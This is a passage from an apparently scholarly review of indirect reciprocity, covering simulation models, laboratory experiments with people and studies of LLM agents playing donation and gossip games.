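Forgiveness might seem a natural remedy for the way private opinions undermine the leading eight. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. With generous judgement, an observer sometimes gives a good reputation to someone who would be bad under the rule. With generous action, a donor sometimes helps someone the rule requires them to refuse.

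Their first simulations had 90 players. A third followed the standing rule (L1), a third were unconditional cooperators and a third were defectors. Observers misread 5% of acts in the runs with errors, and generous players forgave 5% of the time. Everyone began with a good reputation, and the simulations ran for two million rounds.

| Errors | Generosity | Rule-followers who see each other as bad | Rule-followers who see a defector as good |
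|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0% | 0% |
| No | In judgement | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Yes | None | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Yes | In judgement | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Yes | In action | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous judgement made rule-followers think worse of one another, even when nobody misread anything. Suppose Ann, Carol and Dan all follow the same rule, and Carol privately forgives Ben, a defector, while Ann and Dan still think he is bad. Carol may now waste help on Ben. If she sees Ann refuse him, she thinks Ann has refused a good person and judges Ann bad. When Carol later refuses Ann, Dan sees her refuse someone he considers good, and thinks badly of Carol.

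If Carol instead helps Ben while still thinking badly of him, the others can see what she did. They still agree that Ben is bad, and under the standing rule Carol keeps her good reputation. Generous action can even prevent quarrels. If Carol has misread one of Ann's acts and wrongly thinks her bad, helping her anyway keeps Carol from looking bad to everyone who still thinks well of Ann. This probably explains the small fall from 11.6% to 10.9%.

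The benefit of generosity rarely outweighed the help it gave defectors. In simulations of learning with 50 players, b = 5 and c = 1, defectors' average share under the standing rule rose from 65.8% without generosity to 67.0% with generous action and 78.6% with generous judgement. Generous action slightly helped the staying rule (L7), raising its followers' share from 24.3% to 27.4%. Consistent standing (L2), the most successful rule, did best without generosity, and the other five rules never became established at any level of generosity.

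Forgiveness works better in generous scoring than under rules such as stern judging, because generous scorers ignore the recipient's reputation. They forgive privately, so two observers may disagree about a recipient, but this does not affect how either judges a donor who refuses to help him. Helping a bad recipient costs the donor c under both kinds of rule. It always earns a good score under generous scoring, but under stern judging the donor may lose a good reputation. Schmid, Shati and colleagues conclude that under complex norms, forgiveness is useful only if observers decide on it jointly.

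### Competition with helping anyone after being helped

Upstream reciprocity, also called generalised reciprocity, is another alternative to scoring. A player who uses it treats the next person according to how the last person treated her. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) added it to the unified model in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*.

Generalised reciprocity can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, but only if players forgive very little. By Pal and colleagues' formulas, in a population of 50 with very long games, no errors, b = 4 and c = 1, players can forgive up to 75% of refusals under direct or indirect reciprocity, but only about 6% under generalised reciprocity. When Ann refuses Ben, he responds by refusing whoever he meets next. The consequences for Ann are so spread out that even a little forgiveness makes refusing worthwhile, and larger populations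 allow even less forgiveness.

Generalised reciprocity still harmed cooperation in simulations where players rarely tried new strategies. In one setting where direct reciprocity had produced abundant cooperation, the three kinds became about equally common once generalised reciprocity was available. While everybody helped, cooperators who used direct reciprocity earned the same as those who passed help on to anyone, so the second group could replace the first by drift, and defectors then invaded. This is the 1998 cycle with a different intermediate step, which selection again cannot prevent.

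In the model with generalised reciprocity, direct reciprocity became dominant and cooperation was stable when players tried a random strategy in about one update in ten. With much more or much less experimentation, cooperation fell to around 50%. In the unified model without generalised reciprocity, experimentation had mainly damaged cooperation based on scores. In both models, direct reciprocity holds up best against a steady supply of new strategies, provided that the same people meet often enough.

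### Games other than the donation game

Help in the donation game costs the same whatever the partner does, so a single value of g can make helping everyone equally worthwhile. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, examined games in which the cost depends on the partner's choice.

Suppose that helping costs 1 if the partner also helps and 1.5 if the partner refuses. A reward of 1 exactly offsets the cost of helping a helper, but leaves Ann worse off when she helps someone who refuses. A reward of 1.5 exactly offsets the cost of helping someone who refuses, but leaves her better off when she helps a helper. With either reward, she can gain by predicting what her partner will do, so helping and refusing no longer always give her the same payoff, as they did when generous scoring was protected.

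Hübner and colleagues proved this for all pairwise dilemmas in which the effect of one player's choice depends on the other's. If there are more than two players and any observation errors, no equilibrium exists in which players respond only to a person's last act towards others, except for strategies that ignore other people's acts, such as always refusing. Generous scoring therefore stops being an equilibrium if the donation game's payoffs change even slightly in this way. Clark and colleagues' simple records, by contrast, work only outside the donation game.

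Hübner and colleagues restored cooperation by letting players consider what both people did in the encounter they observed. A player can then reward helping a refuser more than helping a helper. They proved that this allows full cooperation to be an equilibrium in every pairwise social dilemma, even with private opinions, if games are long enough and errors rare enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who deviate from these equilibria again earn the same payoff, and the strategies are not evolutionarily stable.

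## Experiments with people

In the models, some players base their decisions on the recipient's score, some only on their own score, and some on why somebody refused to donate. Since 2000, experimenters have looked for all three types among volunteers playing the donation game for money.

### Rewarding people who give

Wedekind and Milinski (2000) reported the first test in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*. They divided 79 Swiss students into eight groups of nine or ten. In each of six rounds, every student was a donor once and a recipient once, and a donor could pay 2 Swiss francs to give the recipient 4. The students played under pseudonyms and knew that nobody could return their help directly. Before deciding, the donor saw every decision the recipient had made so far.

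In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher average scores than those whom donors refused. If donors had ignored the scores, seven or more groups would have shown this difference only about once in 28 experiments. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, adds that students who seldom gave tended to choose recipients with very high scores.

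Twenty years later, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, counted nine experiments that had repeated the design with variations, all with the same main result. They then ran a closer copy in London with 60 participants, who could give up £0.50 so that the recipient got £2. On average, recipients who got money had scores 0.92 above the mean for their group and round, and those who got nothing had scores 0.46 below it. The London experiment did not reproduce the second finding, that the least generous players are the choosiest.

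The main result in this sample depends on how the data are analysed. Like Wedekind and Milinski, Russell and colleagues measured each score against the group's average for the round and left out players who always gave or never gave. When they analysed the individual decisions with a different statistical model, the recipient's score had a significant effect only if they kept both of these steps. Leaving out those players also means that the test cannot show how common discriminators are.

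In the London game, players' final scores had no reliable relation to their earnings. Those who gave most often earned less, partly because the computer happened to pick some players as donors more often than others, which left them fewer turns as recipients. Russell and colleagues think twelve rounds are too few for a good reputation to bring much in return.

### Helping in order to be seen

A donor who helps a good recipient also improves her own score, so her choice alone doesn't show whether she is responding to the recipient's score or to her own. Seinen and Schram (2006), in *Social status and group norms*, used a longer game in which donors saw the recipient's last six decisions. Many donors responded to the recipient's score, but a substantial share also responded to their own.

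Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated indirect reciprocity from reputation building by hiding half of the scores. Eighty students in Zurich played in five sessions, each with 16 people and 80 periods. Helping cost 6 points and gave the recipient 15. A player's score consisted of their last five decisions as donor. Donors could see the scores of half the players for the first 40 periods and those of the other half for the last 40. Everyone knew this in advance. A donor with a hidden score could therefore reward a good recipient but could not gain a reputation by doing so.

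The table gives the share of encounters in which donors helped.

| | Recipient's score visible | Recipient's score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's score visible** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's score hidden** | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when others could see their score. But donors with hidden scores also helped good recipients more than bad ones in all five sessions, and they responded to the recipient's score more strongly than donors with visible scores did. Rewarding others is therefore a motive in its own right. Plain kindness apparently is too, since 32% of donors helped when neither score was visible.

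Engelmann and Fischbacher also calculated how much a player earned per period by keeping each visible score. The chances of receiving help in the table below follow from these earnings, because a player is a donor half the time and a recipient the other half.

| Times helped in last five turns as donor | Chance of receiving help | Net gain per period, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.57 |
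| 2 | 30% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.42 |
| 5 | 66% | 1.92 |

With these payoffs, one more act of help in five turns recovers its cost if it raises the chance of receiving help by at least 8 percentage points. Each of the first four acts raises it by more than that, but the fifth raises it by only about 1 point, because donors treated a player with one refusal in five almost as well as one with none, much as tolerant scorers do. Most players seem to have noticed that a fifth act gained them little. The most common visible score was 4, and the most common hidden score was 0. Players with a visible score below 4 became more likely to help, and those above 4 became less likely.

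This is close to how Leimar and Hammerstein's own-score players behave, but those players ignore the recipient's record. Twenty of the 80 students helped only while their scores were visible, and 12 of these showed no clear regard for the recipient's record. These 12 are the invaders that the theory predicts. The other eight favoured good recipients, although they had nothing to gain. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that they wanted to maintain others' incentive to help.

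Students who adjusted strongly to being seen and ignored recipients' records earned 1.23 times their session's average. Students who rewarded good recipients and adjusted little or not at all earned 0.69 times the average. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that the first type would soon drive out the second if payoffs determined who reproduced. Adjusting to being seen raised earnings by a statistically significant amount, but ignoring the recipient's record did not.

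People also protect their reputations in other games. Milinski describes an experiment in which groups of six alternated between a public goods game and the donation game under the same pseudonyms. Those who hadn't contributed to the common pool received less help in the next donation round, and contributions stayed high. After round 16, some groups learned that no more donation rounds would follow, and their contributions collapsed.

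In a later version by Dirk Semmann and colleagues, each player had two names in the public goods game, only one of which carried over to the donation game. Across the 20 groups, players contributed much more under the name that carried over. Similarly, helping in Engelmann and Fischbacher's sessions dropped in the last two periods, almost entirely among players who had helped for the sake of their scores.

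Scores can also describe groups instead of individuals. In simulations by Nax and colleagues, group scores destroyed cooperation. Duca and Nax, in *Groups and scores* (2018), tested several kinds of score with 192 people in multiplayer games. According to Russell and colleagues, giving everyone in a group the same score did no better than individual image scoring at keeping cooperation from declining.

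### A player who always refuses

In all of these experiments, a donor lost as much score for refusing a selfish recipient as for refusing a generous one. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, asked whether players would nevertheless judge the two refusals differently, as they would if they followed standing, which excuses a refusal to help someone in bad standing.

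The experimenters formed 23 groups of six people and added a seventh player to each, whom they had secretly instructed never to give. The groups played 16 rounds. Image scorers and followers of standing should both refuse to give to this player, but only image scorers should then refuse the donors who refused him.

The other players refused donors who had refused the instructed player almost as often as scoring predicts and much more often than standing predicts. These donors seem to have expected this, because they compensated by refusing others less often, which they would have had no reason to do if people excused them. In 12 of the groups, players received information about whom a recipient had previously helped or refused, and in the other 11 they saw only the recipient's own decisions. The extra information made no obvious difference.

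Milinski argues that standing is too hard to use in everyday life, because an observer has to trace a chain of earlier refusals and cannot judge if one link is missing. A score is much more robust, since a person with 15 more acts of help than refusals still has a good score if observers missed a few of the acts. People might have learned to use scores because they so often lacked the information to use standing.

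This could explain why people bring a habit of scoring into the laboratory. It is less clear why they would keep to it in this experiment, where the chain had only one link and everybody saw the instructed player refuse in every round.

### Looking up the reason

Later experimenters made it easier to find the reasons for a recipient's past decisions. Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, had 160 people play 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250, so the gain from cooperation was small. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also click on one of these decisions to see what the recipient had known at the time about the person he helped or refused. The click was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

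Donors used the option in slightly more than half of their decisions when it was free and in about a tenth when it cost 5 points. They looked mostly at refusals, which accounted for 62.5% of requests when looking was free and 87.5% when it cost points. They were most likely to look when the recipient had a mixed record and the reason could therefore determine whether they gave.

Donors who looked up why a recipient had refused someone often helped if that person had been selfish and seldom helped if that person had been generous. The reason for an act of help affected their decisions much less. Groups helped in 60% of encounters when the reasons were free to look up, 51% when they cost points and 48% when they were unavailable, but with so few groups these differences could be due to chance.

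Swakman and colleagues also analysed each person separately and could classify 131 of the 160. The most common type used only the recipient's own decisions, helping 4% of recipients who had refused three times and 81% of those who had helped three times. A substantial number also responded to the reasons for the recipient's decisions, and all but one of them responded to the reasons for refusals. A few cared only about their own record, and helped 60% of the time after refusing twice but 15% of the time after helping twice.

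### Excusers and their opposites

In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) gave donors information that could explain a recipient's last choice. Their 168 participants played 11 periods in groups of 12 and never met the same person twice. Helping gave the recipient 25 points and cost the donor 5 in half of the groups and 10 in the other half. From the third period on, donors learned what the recipient had done last time and whether the recipient's partner in that encounter had helped or refused the time before. In the fifth and eleventh periods, participants stated what they would do for each of the four possible records, which gave a full strategy for each participant.

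On average, the reason for a refusal made little difference. In the last period of the low-cost groups, participants would help 43% of those who had refused a helper and 42% of those who had refused a refuser. In the high-cost groups the figures were 44% and 38%, so participants were slightly less likely to help those whose refusal was better justified.

The individual strategies explain these averages. The table shows how many of the 84 people at each cost level chose each strategy in the last period.

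| Strategy | Cost 5 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 23 | 25 |
| Refuse anyone who refused last time | 21 | 25 |
| Refuse only those who refused a helper | 11 | 5 |
| Refuse only those who refused a refuser | 13 | 6 |
| Help no one | 6 | 12 |
| Anything else | 10 | 11 |

Sixteen people forgave justified refusals, as the standing strategy requires, while nineteen forgave only unjustified ones. Neither group seems to have chosen at random, since most people who used either strategy in the fifth period still used it in the eleventh.

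Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted a stable mixture of the first four strategies in the table, and 77% of participants chose one of them. The researchers regard this as support for their theory and for the importance of standing. However, these four are all the strategies that help everyone who helped last time, so the result is weaker support than it seems and mainly confirms that most people reward recent helpers.

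In an earlier experiment of this kind, by Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels (2005), players helped more when they had information about reasons. Gaudeul and colleagues calculated that players in its low-cost groups helped 71% of those who had refused a refuser and 50% of those who had refused a helper, but these figures rest on only 17 decisions.

The same data can be used to test Leimar and Hammerstein's claim that a self-interested donor should ignore the recipient's record. A donor who helps is more likely to be helped by the next donor, and the table shows how much this was worth in the last period, given what participants said they would do.

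| Cost of helping | Recipient's last act | Chance of help next time if one refuses | Chance if one helps | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | helped | 43% | 92% | 12.25 |
| 5 | refused | 42% | 82% | 10 |
| 10 | helped | 44% | 77% | 8.25 |
| 10 | refused | 38% | 77% | 9.75 |

At the lower cost, helping earned a player more than it cost, whatever the recipient had done, so a player who cared only about money should have helped everybody. At the higher cost, helping earned slightly less than it cost, again whatever the recipient had done, so such a player should have helped nobody. At both costs, more people discriminated than followed the most profitable strategy.

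### Judging one's own group and others

If following a donor's reasons is hard work, people might do it only where it matters most to them, among members of their own group. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, tested this online with 604 participants in Japan. They first divided the participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Each participant read 16 short descriptions of a donor who had helped or refused a recipient, and rated the donor from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The recipient had either helped in all of the last five rounds or refused in all of them. Donor and recipient could each belong to the participant's group or the other one.

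Participants did take reasons into account. They rated donors who had refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who had refused a bad one, and donors who had helped a good recipient about 4 points higher than donors who had helped a bad one. Donors who had refused a bad recipient still got ratings only near the middle of the scale, as in an earlier study by Hitoshi Yamamoto and colleagues that used similar descriptions. People therefore seem to excuse a justified refusal only partly, which places them between image scoring and standing.

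Group membership mattered less than Tateishi and Imada had expected. When a donor had helped, whom he had helped affected his rating by about 6 points more if both people belonged to the participant's own group than if both belonged to the other. When a donor had refused, his reason counted equally for both groups. Participants gave somewhat higher ratings when both people were from their own group, but they also considered reasons when judging outsiders. However, every description contained all the facts, so participants would have saved little effort by ignoring some of them.

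Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would hypothetically give money to each donor themselves. The answers contradicted the ratings: participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada suspect that people disliked recipients who had helped five times out of five because they seemed excessively generous. But participants were also more willing to give to donors who had *helped* such recipients, which doesn't fit this explanation. The finding remains unexplained, and it means we can't assume that people who rate a refusal as excusable will also act on that rating.

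### Too hard, or not interested?

People may use simple scoring either because they care about the reasons for a refusal but find them too hard to follow, or because they give those reasons little weight even when they are easy to see. The four experiments that bear most directly on this question differ in how strong the evidence against the refused person was and how easily players could understand it.

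| Experiment | Evidence about the person refused | How players saw it | Did they excuse the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | refused in every round | in play, among the acts of seven people | hardly |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | one decision | on screen | not on average |
| Swakman and colleagues | up to three decisions | on screen, on request | yes, if they had asked |
| Tateishi and Imada | five decisions, all alike | in a short description | partly, in ratings |

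People excused refusals where the evidence was both strong and easy to read, so the difficulty of reading it probably explains part of the result with the instructed player. Tateishi and Imada suggest this too, because their participants only judged a game while Milinski's had to play one, but they say they have no firm basis for it. None of the four experiments varied the strength of the evidence separately from how easy it was to read, and in the one with the clearest evidence, no money depended on the answers.

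But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. In Swakman and colleagues' free groups, donors could see the reason with one click, yet they made nearly half of their decisions without looking. Those who looked had chosen to, so their strong response shows how interested people use reasons, not how the average person would. In a 2009 experiment by Aljaž Ule and colleagues, which also sold reasons for a small fee, players who rewarded helpers on their record alone were about twice as common as those who also considered reasons. Most likely, a minority of people weigh reasons when they can get them cheaply, and a larger number use simple scores even when reasons are free.

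A mixture of this kind fits poorly with the theory of the leading eight, which assumes that everyone judges by the same rule. A donor who refuses to help a defector can't know whether the next person will consider her refusal justified. In Gaudeul and colleagues' low-cost groups, she would on average have lost twice as much as she saved by refusing.

### What a session leaves out

None of these experiments can show the cycles of the 1998 simulation, because those cycles need strategies to spread or die out over many generations, and a laboratory session is at most one lifetime. Engelmann and Fischbacher's players had 80 encounters each, far more than the six or so in a lifetime of the long simulation, but the same 16 people played throughout a session. Swakman and colleagues saw helping decline over 100 rounds in groups where reasons were unavailable or cost points, but this was the same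 people changing their behaviour.

The experiments confirm that the types in the models coexist, but they can't show that payoffs produced this mix, because participants brought habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again and care what others think of them. Engelmann and Fischbacher note that a player with a hidden score may still behave as if somebody were watching, and the experimenter was in fact observing the players.

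Payoffs measured in one session also apply only to that session's mix of people. Students who helped only to raise their own scores did well because enough others rewarded good scores. If they had replaced those others, no one would have rewarded good scores, and both the amount of helping and their lead would have shrunk.

The records in these games were also accurate, because the experimenters supplied them. Players therefore had little chance to develop the private misunderstandings that cause most of the loss of cooperation in the models of Hilbe and colleagues. An experiment on such misunderstandings would have to let players see different acts, or see them wrongly, and then measure whether their opinions of one another diverge.

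## Experiments with AI agents

Unlike volunteers in a laboratory, AI agents can play for many generations, although they too bring habits with them, in their case from training.

When a language model plays the donation game, a program writes a prompt describing the rules, the recipient's record and the donor's resources. The model replies with a decision, and the program updates the players' resources and writes the next prompt. Each player, or agent, has its own name and history, but all the agents in a population usually run on the same model.

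### Strategies passed on as advice

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. A donor can give up any share of its units, and the recipient receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles for 12 rounds, never meet the same partner twice, and do not know when the game will end. If nobody gives, everyone ends with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, the average is 30,720 units, because the total doubles in every round after the first.

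Each agent writes itself a one-sentence strategy before playing. As a donor, it sees a chain of up to three past gifts. Suppose Ann is Ben's donor in round 4. She learns what share of his resources Ben gave to Carol in round 3, what share Carol gave to Dan in round 2, and what share Dan gave in round 1. She does not see what Ben gave before round 3.

The six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each writes its own modified version. This continues for ten generations. The table summarises five runs with each model, and five more in which donors could also punish by spending x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units.

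| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over ten generations | grew in three of five runs | no reliable growth, several crashes | fell slightly in all five runs |
| Change in average donation per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Encounters with punishment, where allowed | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |
| Resources when punishment was allowed | rose | fell sharply | changed little |

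In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to succeed, but five runs are too few to establish this.

Claude agents hardly ever punished, doing so in about four of 7,200 encounters if the figure covers all five runs. Any benefit must therefore have come from the threat of punishment, or from chance, since results varied widely between runs. Gemini agents punished so often that they destroyed much of their resources.

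It is unclear how much of Claude's improvement was due to selection. Survivors had been more generous than eliminated agents in six generations of the best Claude run and in two of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often wrote less generous ones. Donations could therefore have risen or fallen without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) repeats this caution and includes a control without selection, but its agents trade in a market instead of playing the donation game.

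### What the agents looked at

The agents invented their own ways of using the record. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation takes a weighted average of the three gifts (76% weight on the recipient's own, 19% on its partner's and 5% on the one before), adds 19 percentage points, and keeps the result between 28% and 89%. If everyone used it, donations would soon reach the 89% limit.

The strategy is close to image scoring because it depends mostly on the recipient's last act. It also uses the partner's behaviour, but in the opposite way from standing. Suppose Ben gave Carol 30% and Dan gave 50%. Leaving out some small adjustments, the strategy gives Ben about 60% if Carol had given 80%, but only 46% if she had given 10%. Under standing, Ben's small gift would be easier to excuse if Carol had given little.

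When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and Gemini's gains disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a longer chain of past gifts either allows richer norms or lets a donor estimate how generous the population is. The Claude strategy fits the second explanation better.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with current models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) comes close, but it uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which partners meet again.

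In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models in four games. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which helping costs 1 and gives the other player 2, the same ratio as in Vallinder and Hughes's game. All six models always refused to help when they played once without any record. In the version with reputations, partners changed every round, and each player saw its partner's past encounters and those of the partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated far less when partners changed than when the same players stayed together, and binding contracts or a trusted mediator worked better than either.

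Tewolde and colleagues then used the replicator equation to let the more successful models become more common. This raised cooperation under the reputation system and the other mechanisms. Selection acted on the models, not on strategies that change from one generation to the next.

### Written gossip

In those experiments the program supplies an accurate record. Zhu, Lin and colleagues removed that record in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (February 2026). Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then writes a short public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and all later donors can read it.

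Nine agents played 36 encounters, one for each possible pair, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each agent was a donor only four times. The prompt told agents to maximise their own long-term payoff. It also said either that the game would continue indefinitely or that it would end after 36 rounds, but the program stopped both versions after 36 rounds. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

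| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models. These models helped only when helping could benefit them. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody gains by helping in it, so nobody gains by building a good reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the 1998 model with two rounds, discriminators still help in the last round because they inherit a strategy and do not plan.

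Zhu and colleagues used free text for reputations. They also calculated an image score for each agent, but only to measure the results, and the agents never saw it. Most messages praised agents that helped, but reasoning models mostly criticised those that refused. Replacing the text with a single digit, 1 or 0, sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents knew which digit was good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they did with text.

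It is harder to tell whether the agents excused justified refusals, because the main measures count all refusals the same way. In one test, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help, and the others gradually stopped helping it. But this agent posted no messages, so refusing it could not damage a donor's reputation. The test therefore doesn't address the problem that Leimar and Hammerstein raised.

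The same problem appears in the theory. Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that gossip can sustain helping if players value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one. Their players help anyone without a bad report and refuse everyone else. A donor with a clean record who refuses a reported defector would receive a bad report too and lose all later help. By the proof's own arithmetic, the donor does better to help the defector. A rule that excuses such refusals, as standing does, would fix this problem.

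### How language models judge donors

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of donors who helped or refused someone, and asked them to judge the donors. Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad recipient, but they disagreed about refusing one, so their judgments fell between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing.

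Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 players who were unconditional cooperators, defectors or discriminators, with b/c = 5 and a 1% error rate. When everyone shared the same judgements, average cooperation depended strongly on the rule.

| Rule of judgement | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Llama 3.3 70B, the only model whose judgments were close to stern judging, produced the most cooperation when opinions were shared and almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgments were close to image scoring, produced a moderate amount in both cases. When Pires and colleagues instructed models to judge in a way that would maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. Image scoring works well when opinions are private, but it produces less cooperation than standing when they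 are shared.

Wei and colleagues studied similar questions in a three-player game. In their theory, stable cooperation requires a player with a good reputation to help if both other players are good and to refuse if exactly one is bad. Language models were more willing to approve of refusing help as a punishment when the prompt gave more information about reputations, but they did not follow the whole rule.

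### Agents that learn from payoffs

Language models are trained on much text about reputation, perhaps including the theory itself, whereas simpler learning agents start without such knowledge. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, published in May 2026, a single agent learns both how much to give and how to rate donors who have dealt with it, with gifts and ratings expressed as numbers between 0 and 1.

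Learning is difficult because a gift benefits the giver only several encounters later, through other players' opinions. The agent therefore builds a model of each opponent from what it has observed, then calculates how a slightly larger gift or a slightly better rating would change everyone's reputations and, as a result, its own later income.

The opponents follow fixed rules, and the main tests use simple standing and stern judging instead of image scoring. Against a mixture of defectors and players who give more when reputations are high, the agent earned 99% of what full cooperation would yield. Agents trained with other learning methods treated everyone alike. When each pair met only once, as image scoring theory assumes, the agent's earnings fell to 79% of that amount. It still considered recipients' reputations but gave every donor the same rating. Its ratings had apparently been useful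 mainly because it would meet the same players again.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, from September 2026, uses image scoring itself. Each of 100 agents keeps a running estimate of what helping and refusing are worth, usually does whichever looks better, and occasionally tries the other. On average over 100 runs, agents that started by refusing everyone learned to help good recipients when b = 5, c = 1, and donors knew the recipient's reputation 90% of the time.

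The stability condition is γq > c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff. It closely resembles Nowak and Sigmund's condition, but depends on patience instead of long lives. Constant refusal is also stable, but the agents learn from samples of only 64 encounters, and the resulting random errors let them escape it. Chance has the same effect in the small population of the 1998 simulation. Agents also learned the right behaviour for each of the leading eight norms when they were judged by that norm.

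These agents always refused bad recipients, so the simulation does not test Leimar and Hammerstein's objection. With γ = 0.999, a good reputation is worth about 0.999 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the donor, so an agent free to choose would gain about 3.5 by helping a bad recipient.

### Is there a cycle?

None of these experiments reproduces the 1998 cycle, in which unconditional cooperators replace discriminators, defectors invade, and discriminators return. The table shows how much their set-ups differ from the original model.

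| Set-up | Players | What a donor knows | How behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 simulation | 100 | a score | inheritance, with rare random mutation |
| Vallinder and Hughes | 12 | a chain of up to three gifts | new agents rewrite survivors' strategies |
| Zhu and colleagues | 9 | written messages | agents reason about future payoffs |
| *The Reciprocity Gradient* | 3 to 30 | ratings by past recipients | one agent learns and the others stay fixed |
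| *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* | 100 | good or bad, nine times in ten | each agent learns from its own payoffs |

The gossip experiment has no generations, and the opponents in *The Reciprocity Gradient* never change. In the September study, agents under image scoring cannot become unconditional cooperators, so the step that starts the decline in cooperation is missing. The study does find a cycle in a repeated game where agents choose among whole strategies. After leaving constant refusal, they rotate among generous tit for tat, unconditional help and a strategy that does the opposite of what the partner last did. But cooperation stays close to 100% throughout, and defectors do not return.

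The closest resemblance to the 1998 cycles is in Vallinder and Hughes's Gemini runs, several of which became more cooperative and then crashed. In the 1998 model, players stopped paying attention to recipients' records before stingy players spread, and the measurements of average resources cannot show whether this happened among the Gemini agents. The Gemini runs also lasted only ten generations, compared with ten million in the 1998 run.

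In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, half the population writes new strategies every generation, aiming to earn more. If such agents work out what a good reputation is worth, cooperation could collapse much faster than in Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, where it collapsed through slow drift.
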